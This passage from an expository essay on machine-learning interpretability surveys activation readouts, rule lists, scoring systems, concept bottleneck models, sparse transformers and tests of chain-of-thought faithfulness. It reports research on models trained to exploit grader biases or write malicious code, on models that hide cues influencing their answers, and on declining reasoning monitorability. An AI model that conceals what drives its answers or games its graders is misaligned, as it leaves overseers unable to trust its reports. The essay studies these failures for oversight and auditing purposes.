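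Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8" by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it computes the number of legs.

A label can also be present without affecting the answer. In one experiment, the model read passages in an unnamed language, and the researchers replaced the label for that language with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". In another, it read text with lines of a certain length, and they replaced the numbers for that length with different ones.

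| Task | Is the label in the readout? | Does the answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Almost always |
| Name an author who wrote in that language | Yes | Almost always |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | Hardly ever |
| State the length of a line | Often | Usually |
| Give the first letter of that number | Often | Usually |
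| Continue the text with lines of that length | Almost never | No |

After researchers swap the model's label to "French", it still continues a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. When it continues text with lines of a certain length, it clearly uses that length, but no label for it appears in the readout. A label in the readout is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary evidence that the model is using a concept, so researchers have to run the swap to find out whether it is.

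The researchers then suppressed the most active labelled directions. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with an intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the results, because the model did much better on mathematical word problems when it could write out its steps.

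The lens may help with audits. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit an automated grader's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. The researchers knew what both models had been trained to do, which makes such words easier to recognise as important.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles when someone interrupts a task and asks it to. On a test about fabricated software bugs, with no interruptions, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the readouts. Suppressing 176 labelled directions for such words raised the trained model's score back to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a test of deceptive role-play, suppression reversed only part of the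 improvement.

Much of the public argument about this paper concerns consciousness, because the paper compares the labelled directions to a theory of how the human brain makes information available for speech and reasoning. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the method unfalsifiable as a way of tracking consciousness, and warns that experiments on language models are very hard to control and that the paper seems unlikely ever to go through peer review. The criticism about consciousness doesn't affect the method's use for explanation, which the swaps test directly. The concerns about experimental control and peer review are good reasons to want independent replication. The paper has had some outside scrutiny. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that the study changed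 partly in response to questions they asked while writing their commentary, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Wrong labels and missing ones

A label can be too broad or too narrow and still fit every example it was based on. If an internal feature in a lender's language model is active in texts about payday loans, the labels "payday loans", "debt" and "money trouble" would all fit, but each implies something different about how the lender treats an applicant with a mortgage. Defenders of these methods can reply that this calls for better tests. Researchers can try the label on near misses, such as texts about mortgages or gambling losses, and can change the feature to see whether the output changes as expected from the label. Causal abstraction, a stricter form of this second test, requires a whole explanation to respond to such changes as the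 network does. Concept bottleneck models avoid the problem because their concepts are named before training starts.

Like attribution scores, a list of labels leaves out how its items are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. Attention rules and formulas for units can express such relations, but so far they cover only small parts of a computation. Other methods translate activations into free text, which can also describe relations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods need more computation and that the text may include things that the activations don't contain.

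The most serious objection is that these methods leave most of the network undescribed. The labelled directions account for at most 10% of the variation in Claude's activations, and most of the internal features that sparse autoencoders find lie outside them. Gurnee and colleagues' best reply is that a small share of the variation can have most of the influence. For 90 questions with an intermediate step, they found the direction for that step without using the lens, then split it into a part that the labels could express and a remainder. The labelled part carried about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the labelled part from changing as a result.

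That reply works for questions that require the model to combine facts deliberately, but not for things the model does automatically, such as continuing a passage in Spanish or keeping lines to a certain length. A lender's language model might also respond automatically to an applicant's postcode or writing style. An auditor who searched the readouts for "postcode" and found nothing therefore couldn't conclude that the model ignores postcodes.

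## The case for models that are interpretable from the start

A lender worried about postcodes could stop searching its network for them and switch to a model its staff can read in full. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should generally use interpretable models for decisions that can seriously affect someone's life. She usually calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know. For example, a lending model could be restricted so that a higher income never counts against an applicant.

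### A dilemma about explanations

If an explanation always agreed with an opaque model, it could replace the model. The lender, for example, could apply the formula "(income AND no default) OR guarantor" instead of the loan unit's weights. But if the explanation sometimes disagrees with the model, nobody can rely on it. Rules that match a network on 90% of applicants are wrong about the other 10%, and those applicants can't tell that the rules are wrong about them. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rules and the network use the same inputs. Rudin also argues that opaque models are seldom worth this trouble. On tables with meaningful columns, such as income and past defaults, much simpler models are often about as accurate.

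The dilemma is a strong objection to surrogates for a whole model, but it doesn't apply to some other explanations. A proof that an adequate income and a clean record guarantee approval is correct without reproducing the network, though so far solvers can find such proofs only for fairly small networks. Fidelity estimates for each branch of an extracted tree also give people some idea of where to distrust the tree. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about accuracy. If an opaque model found many more tumours than any readable one, a hospital might reasonably accept imperfect explanations.

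Rudin also has practical objections to opaque models. A judge may need to combine a risk score with facts that the score leaves out. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. If the form had only three entries, about 3% would.

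She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

A regulator would need to know which models count as interpretable, but *No silver bullet* objects that the term has no rigorous definition. Rudin accepts that no single definition fits every field. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for a ban than for the reporting rule, because under that rule critics could judge for themselves whether the lender's alternative was readable.

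### Rule lists with a proof that nothing better exists

People have written rule lists by hand for decades, but finding the best one for a set of data is a hard computing problem. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced an algorithm for it called CORELS. From ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, it produced this list for predicting an arrest within two years:

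1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS builds lists from the top down. Later rules can't change a decision made by an earlier one, so every longer list makes at least the mistakes of the rules it starts with. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and two opening rules misclassify 35% of all cases. Any list that begins with those two rules will score at least 0.35 + 0.02 = 0.37, so CORELS discards all of them at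 once. When it has examined or discarded every possible list, the best one it has found is provably optimal.

The proof covers only the training data and the conditions that CORELS could choose from. Still, ordinary tree-learning programs such as C4.5, which choose one split at a time, can't show how far their result is from the best possible tree.

In tests on cases held back from training, the CORELS lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right about 55% of the time, so neither figure is impressive. The comparison also supports Rudin's case less than it seems to, because experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and she thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The result suggests that courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula, not that simple models can replace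 complex ones. Angelino and colleagues' lists were also as accurate as random forests, which is more relevant to Rudin's case.

### Points and curves

A scoring system gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors use hundreds of them. A lender could use one that gives one point for an adequate income, one for a clean record and two for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least two points. This system would make the same eight decisions as the loan unit.

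Here the points are just the rounded weights, but rounding often fails. If ten inputs each have a weight of 0.4, rounding turns all of them into 0, although together they are worth 4. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin describes, therefore searches for whole-number points directly. It minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−*y* × score)) + λ × (number of inputs with points),

where *y* is 1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it did not. The first term is large when the score points the wrong way. With points from −10 to 10 and twenty inputs, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible systems, so RiskSLIM, like CORELS, has to rule out large groups of them without trying each one.

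One of its systems predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. It has five items, each of which adds or subtracts one point, and the predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)). Someone released at 22 with two earlier arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, for a score of 2 and a risk of 73%. Someone released at 45 with the same record loses a point for age instead, for a score of 0 and a risk of 27%. A judge can work out the score on paper and see which factors it leaves out.

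Additive models replace the points with curves:

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

Each *f* is a curve showing how one input variable changes the score. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) distinguishes two modern kinds of additive model. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) build the curves by gradient boosting, which adds many small corrections one after another, while neural additive models learn each curve with a separate small network. The readable model that revealed the misleading patterns for chest pain and heart disease was also additive.

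A sum of separate curves can't represent some combinations of inputs. Suppose a loan is safe if the borrower earns and repays in the same currency, either euros or dollars, and unsafe otherwise. The two safe combinations together use each of the four curve values once, and so do the two unsafe ones, so both pairs have the same total score. The safe combinations therefore can't both score higher than the unsafe ones. Developers can add a term for the two currencies together, which people can still read as a small table, but terms for larger groups of variables quickly become hard to follow.

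Credit scoring provides a direct test of Rudin's claim. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on FICO's data, and that her team's additive model won one of the prizes.

### Many good models, and perhaps a simple one

Rudin gives a technical reason to expect accurate simple models in many fields. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. Suppose a lender tests its models on 1,000 past loans and the best is right about 90% of them. Chance alone typically moves such a figure by about one percentage point, so the lender has little reason to prefer this model to one that is right about 89% of the loans. If the Rashomon set for that margin contains a great many different models,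 at least one is probably simple enough to read.

The last step is a conjecture, because a set could contain millions of complicated models and no simple one. As indirect evidence, Rudin notes that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. The argument is most plausible for outcomes that nobody can predict well, such as rearrest. It is weaker for recognising handwritten digits, where a simple model would have to get nearly every image right to come close to the best models.

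If the argument is correct, it also creates a problem for anyone who is owed reasons for a decision. Two equally accurate models may give different decisions for the same loan applicant. She can learn from a readable rule why the lender's model refused her, but not why the lender chose that model over one that would have approved her. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find most interpretable.

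### Naming the concepts before training

Rule lists and scoring systems need inputs that are individually meaningful, so they are poorly suited to raw pixels. A concept bottleneck model solves this problem by predicting named concepts from an image and then making its decision from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as *f*(*g*(*x*)), where *g* maps an image *x* to concepts and *f* maps the concepts to an output. One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

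They compared three ways of training the two steps with a standard network.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: *f* learns from the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential: *f* learns from the concepts that *g* predicts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint: both steps learn together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

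Using the concepts did not increase error on the x-rays, perhaps because doctors use the same concepts when they assign the grade. On birds, the best version's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's.

A doctor can also correct the model. If it predicts a bone spur where there is only a flaw in the image, she can change that concept and see the new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with radiologists' values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They note that proving the benefit for real radiologists would take careful human studies.

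One version got slightly worse after such corrections. It was a joint model trained to minimise

(error in the grade) + λ × (error in the concepts),

with λ at only 0.01. With so little weight on the concepts, the numbers in the bottleneck had drifted away from the meanings of their labels.

### When a concept carries more than its name

This problem is called leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model for loans expresses "adequate income" as a probability. For applicants with an adequate income, it gives 0.99 if they live in a favoured postcode and 0.90 if they don't. Both numbers round to "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the final step can use the second decimal place to distinguish favoured postcodes from others. The lender's staff see a decision based on income, but it also depends on where applicants live.

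*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leaked information about other concepts from leaked information about the final label. The second kind occurs when *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), meaning that the predicted concept *Ĉ* carries more information about the label *Y* than the true concept *C* does. A low score for this kind of leakage doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the label from the image.

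De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) demonstrate leakage more vividly in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. When they replaced the concepts in an earlier method with random words, it still identified birds about as well as an opaque network, using only one or two of the words per prediction. The method had looked for each concept only in images of the species assigned to it, so learning to detect the word was nearly the same as learning to recognise the species.

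Their own method, developed at MIT and the Politecnico di Milano, takes its concepts from a network that already performs the task:

1. A sparse autoencoder separates the network's activations into internal features.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, looks at images that activate each feature and images that don't, and proposes a name.
3. GPT-4.1 marks whether the named concept is present in up to about 1,000 images.
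4. A new layer learns to predict these concepts, and a simple weighted sum turns them into a decision.

To limit leakage, the researchers restrict how many concepts contribute to each score. On average, five concepts are needed to account for at least 95% of a score. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* inaccurately describes this as using only five concepts for each prediction.

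| Accuracy | Original network | With about five concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 76.2% | 72.2% |

These are good results for such models. An earlier method whose concepts came from a language model reached only 58.1% on birds under the same restriction. The readable last step can also help people find mistakes. In one case, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

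But De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on random words still do much better than chance, so some leakage remains. When ten or more concepts contribute to each score, models that use real concepts are hardly more accurate than those that use random words. The network that detects the concepts also remains opaque. A doctor can see that the model detected blue-gray nests, but not what in the image led to that result.

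### Making a network follow rules

If the lender keeps its neural network, it can still use knowledge injection, which Ciatto and colleagues describe as a way to control a model, whereas extraction is a way to inspect one. One form adds a penalty for broken rules to the training loss. Suppose the lender wants the network to approve everyone who has a guarantor. Let *p* be the network's probability of approval, *y* the decision in the training data (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), and *g* = 1 if there is a guarantor and 0 if not. The loss for one applicant could be

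−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*) + λ*g*(1 − *p*).

The first two terms penalise disagreement with past decisions, and the last penalises breaking the rule. If *p* is 0.7 for an applicant with a guarantor and λ is 2, the last term is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, while for an applicant without a guarantor it is zero.

Suppose a loan officer once refused someone who had a guarantor. For that record, the loss is −ln(1 − *p*) + λ(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 1 − 1/λ as long as λ is at least 1. When λ is 2, training pulls the network towards a probability of 0.5, halfway between the rule and the record. When λ is 10, training pulls it towards 0.9. Such a penalty makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it doesn't make the network easier to read.

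A neuro-symbolic hybrid can enforce the rule exactly by running it as part of the model. The network might read an applicant's documents and give a probability of 0.9 for an adequate income, 0.8 for a clean record and 0.1 for a guarantor. A logic program then applies the formula. If the three facts are independent, the probability of approval is

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)(1 − 0.1) = 0.748.

The rule is now explicit, so any mistake must come from reading the documents or from the rule itself. But a network that learns only from final decisions can still mislabel the facts. Income and a clean record play the same role in the formula, so the network could swap them in every case without changing any approvals. The refused applicant would then be told that her income was too low, when she was actually refused because of her default record. Training the network on some documents in which people have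 marked the individual facts would prevent this.

### The disputed trade-off with accuracy

Ciatto and colleagues report that some experts have observed accuracy falling as interpretability rises, and conclude that designers currently have to choose which to put first. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She points out that comparisons on a fixed dataset leave out what people learn from a readable model. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but her team made much larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the data. The two positions are easier to reconcile when the evidence is separated by type of data.

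Recent results on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 data sets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. EBMs averaged 0.919, while LightGBM and XGBoost, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees, both averaged 0.917. The EBMs' small lead came from 16 artificial data sets, and the published averages imply that the three methods performed almost equally on the real ones. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) found that an additive version of a transformer for tables performed about as well as its opaque counterpart.

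The choice of interpretable model matters a great deal, though. *XNNTab* (2025) tested logistic regression and single decision trees on seven tables, using a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. On one table, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.36, a decision tree 0.93 and XGBoost 0.97. On a third, even the tree scored only 0.45, compared with 0.64 for XGBoost.

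Interpretable models that are also short lose some accuracy. In the comparison of 40 data sets, two deliberately compact models had an average AUC 0.006 to 0.014 below the three leaders. An EBM with 100 input variables has at least 100 curves, so the most accurate interpretable model may still take a long time to read. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables, found that methods that explicitly aim for small models take much longer to train.

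Interpretable image models are usually moderately less accurate than opaque ones. De Santis and colleagues' models were three to seven percentage points less accurate than the original networks, and De Santis told MIT News that opaque models still outperform theirs. Rudin describes a different design, which compares parts of an image with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the networks it is based on. However, the network learns what counts as similar, so people can see that two patches match without knowing in what respect.

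### A readable language model and what it cost

Models that are interpretable from the start are hardest to build for text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes language models that OpenAI trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. After each training step, the algorithm kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

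The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines which closing mark the model produces.

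Another circuit closes nested lists. It measures the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 in a text of ten symbols, but only 0.02 in a text of 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Using the explanation to predict an error is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit alone.

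The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way. The researchers also needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports progress on reading such models one weight at a time, and finds that ordinary models cannot be read this way.

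Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look in them for patterns that larger models share. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, learning to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. But this makes the sparse model another way of explaining an opaque one, which Rudin wanted to avoid.

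### Tasks with no readable alternative

No interpretable model today performs nearly as well as large language models at conversation, translation or writing software. In image recognition, designers can make the final decision readable, but they still need an opaque network to detect concepts or judge similarity. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that interpretable algorithms cannot handle many other real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average health outcomes, even if it is opaque. Rudin replies that she has never seen a high-stakes application that needed a fully opaque model. Her experience is mainly in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables.

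A lender that scores applicants from a table therefore has little reason to use an opaque model unless its own tests show a clear gain in accuracy. If it also wants software to read bank statements and letters, it will need an opaque model for that step. The lender can still limit that model to filling in named facts, show those facts to the applicant, and let a scoring system decide. The applicant with the faulty default record would then see the error before the lender acted on it.

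## The case for letting models explain themselves in words

A lender that uses a language model to read letters and bank statements could also ask it to explain its conclusions in words. The case for such explanations predates today's chatbots. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people need a vocabulary they share with an AI system in order to question and advise it, whatever representations it uses internally. Otherwise people have to learn those representations or exchange raw material with the system, such as video clips and highlighted images. That takes too much effort when a task has many steps. The words also have to come from people, because abstractions that a system develops for its own efficiency may mean nothing to them.

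### Teaching a system human concepts

Under this proposal, developers first collect the concepts that people use for a task. The system then learns to recognise each one, for example by training a classifier on cases where it applies and cases where it doesn't. The system also has to detect when its vocabulary lacks a concept it needs, and get a person's help to add it.

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a working version for software agents that plan a series of actions. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the agent has to jump over a skull to reach a key. Suppose a user asks why the agent doesn't just walk left instead of jumping. The agent's internal model shows that this move would fail, and the method looks for a reason in the user's terms:

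1. List the concepts that don't hold at the moment of failure, such as "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key".
2. Sample similar situations in which moving left works.
3. Cross off every concept that is absent from any of them. If the agent can move left without a ladder and without the key, only "no skull on the left" remains.

The user learns that moving left failed because there was a skull on the left. If the method crosses off every concept, the vocabulary is too small. Because classifiers make mistakes, the full version gives each concept a probability and drops a concept only when its probability becomes very low. This version found the right concept in every test, though in one case with a probability of only 0.51.

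Users can give advice in the same vocabulary. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a system in which a user names the objects that matter for an action, and software finds those objects in the image for the agent.

All this takes a lot of work for a small vocabulary. Sreedharan and colleagues specified ten concepts for each screen of Montezuma's Revenge. A language model already has words for nearly everything, so it can produce explanations without this work. The explanations from the game are better supported, though, because the word "skull" is tied to a tested classifier and the sampled situations are evidence that the skull matters. When a language model writes that it refused an applicant because of her default record, nobody has checked what "default record" refers to in the model or whether the record affected the decision.

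### Reasons, reasoning and self-reports

Suppose someone asks the lender's language model why it refused an application. The reason it gives may be correct, but that text can't have influenced the refusal, which came first.

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write long ones. A language model produces text piece by piece, taking everything written so far as input, so a chain of thought can affect the answer but doesn't have to.

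A report on a model's internal states is a claim about its computation, such as "the postcode changed this output". Researchers can check that claim by removing the postcode and running the model again.

Commercial products blur these distinctions. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that OpenAI's o1 model hides its chain of thought and sometimes shows a tidied summary instead. A customer who reads the summary hasn't seen the original chain of thought, which could have affected the answer.

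### Planting a cue and looking for it in the text

Researchers often test a chain of thought by planting a cause and checking whether the text mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to C.
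4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose accompanying text acknowledges the cue. If 30 answers switch and 12 of the texts acknowledge the cue, the rate is 40%.

In 2023, before there were reasoning models, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether models' explanations mention the cues that influence their answers (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). They found that cues such as an authority's opinion systematically changed the answers without appearing in the explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of cue on two reasoning models. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the cue tended to be longer, so a lack of space doesn't easily explain the omissions.

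Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Five kinds of cue changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

Young used a second method that accepts any text containing certain key phrases and sends the remaining texts to a panel of three other models.

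| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

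The results depend heavily on the method. A text that mentions the professor can pass the key-phrase check even if it then gives unrelated reasons for the answer. The other method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the cue. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

The higher rates in 2026 don't show that models have become more open about their reasons. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% on Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

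The cue appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, by a simple keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. The count can't establish that, because a keyword may appear in a sentence that rejects the cue, and a final answer may leave the cue out because it is short. But whatever the reason for the omission, an applicant who sees only the final answer doesn't learn about the cue.

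In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers insert text into a model's chain of thought that tells it to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein, and gives either an outrageous or a mild reason. As the title states, such text affects the output, but the models don't disclose this.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Failing to mention a cue doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't list every influence on a computation spread over a large network.

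They ran cue tests on three small models, and in every setting at least 80% of the texts failed. They then applied other tests to the failures. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in over 20% of cases, so those texts had affected the answer. Another test altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one model, in at least half of the cases where this test was possible, the answer changed after unlearning at least one of the steps.

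Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how often a selection of *k* responses would include at least one that mentioned the cue. If *n* responses switch to the suggested answer and *c* of them mention the cue, the probability is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For Google's gemma-3-4b-it and the professor cue, it reached nearly 90% with 16 responses. They take this rise as a sign that the single explanations were incomplete. But the formula produces a large rise even when mentions are rare. If 13 of 128 responses mention the cue, a selection of 16 has an 84% chance of including one. A loan applicant gets one explanation, not the best of 16. For cues in hidden data or visual marks, extra responses made little difference, so those omissions look more systematic.

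Their last argument is that a text can pass on a cue's influence without naming the cue. Suppose an applicant's postcode leads the lender's model to write that her income looks unstable, and that sentence then leads the model to refuse her. The sentence is a cause of the refusal, and deleting it might change the result. But it would still mislead her, because she would send in more payslips and never learn about the postcode. Evidence that a text affected the answer therefore does not show that the text discloses the cue behind it.

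Reasoning text is easier to defend when a model can't do the task without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if a calculation needs more consecutive steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write some intermediate results in the text. Choosing the option a professor prefers takes no such calculation, so cue tests may examine reasoning where it is least informative. Some evidence fits this view. In Gurnee and colleagues' suppression experiment, writing out its steps helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with word problems. Young also cites Lanham and colleagues, who cut short Claude models' chains of thought or inserted mistakes and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

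### Text that helps without meaning what it says

Even when a model needs the text, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. Most of the training examples included a record of a search by A\*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell *n* with the lowest value of

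*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*).

Here *g* is the number of steps from the start, and *h* estimates the number of steps remaining by adding the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. A cell one step from the start, with the goal three columns and two rows away, scores 1 + 5 = 6. The models learned to write a similar record before giving a path. Each line of such a record has an exact meaning, unlike a sentence of ordinary prose, so a program can check whether the search is valid.

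For one group of models, the researchers shuffled the records, pairing each maze with the search of a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind.

| Search record in training | Mazes solved | Valid records among the solved mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| From the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled records performed far better than those trained without records, but they never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given. The records they wrote were therefore never an accurate account of how they found the path.

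This shows that useful reasoning text can be meaningless, but not that it usually is. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained only on mazes, and the researchers deliberately gave them records that didn't match those mazes. Models trained on matching records nearly always produced valid text on familiar mazes. Validity fell to 52% on mazes that needed longer searches than those in training, but this test is strict because one wrong step invalidates a whole record.

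The result of further training is more relevant to commercial models. The researchers rewarded another model, also trained on matching records, only for correct paths. The share of mazes it solved rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of solved mazes with valid records fell from 81% to 43%. Validity barely changed in the model from the table.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that chains of thought in large models deserve no more trust, since developers typically reward correct answers and ignore the text that precedes them. The text resembles human reasoning because the models learned from human writing, and any match with the model's actual computation may be accidental. They cite DeepSeek, which found that an early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Retraining it to write readable English reduced its accuracy, with no measured gain in the validity of the reasoning.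 According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessors, meaning it was harder to use for checking the model's behaviour.

The critics recommend checking a model's answer instead of trusting its written explanation. That works for a maze or a mathematical proof, but a loan refusal can't be checked this way, so the applicant still needs the reasons.

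Kambhampati's earlier case for shared symbols is compatible with this criticism. Sreedharan and colleagues' system tied each word to a classifier and tested each reason against the agent's own model. A chain of thought has no such checks, but training a model on verified statements about its own computation could add them.

### Training models to describe their own computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran interventions on a language model and recorded the results. They then trained a copy of the model to predict those results in words.

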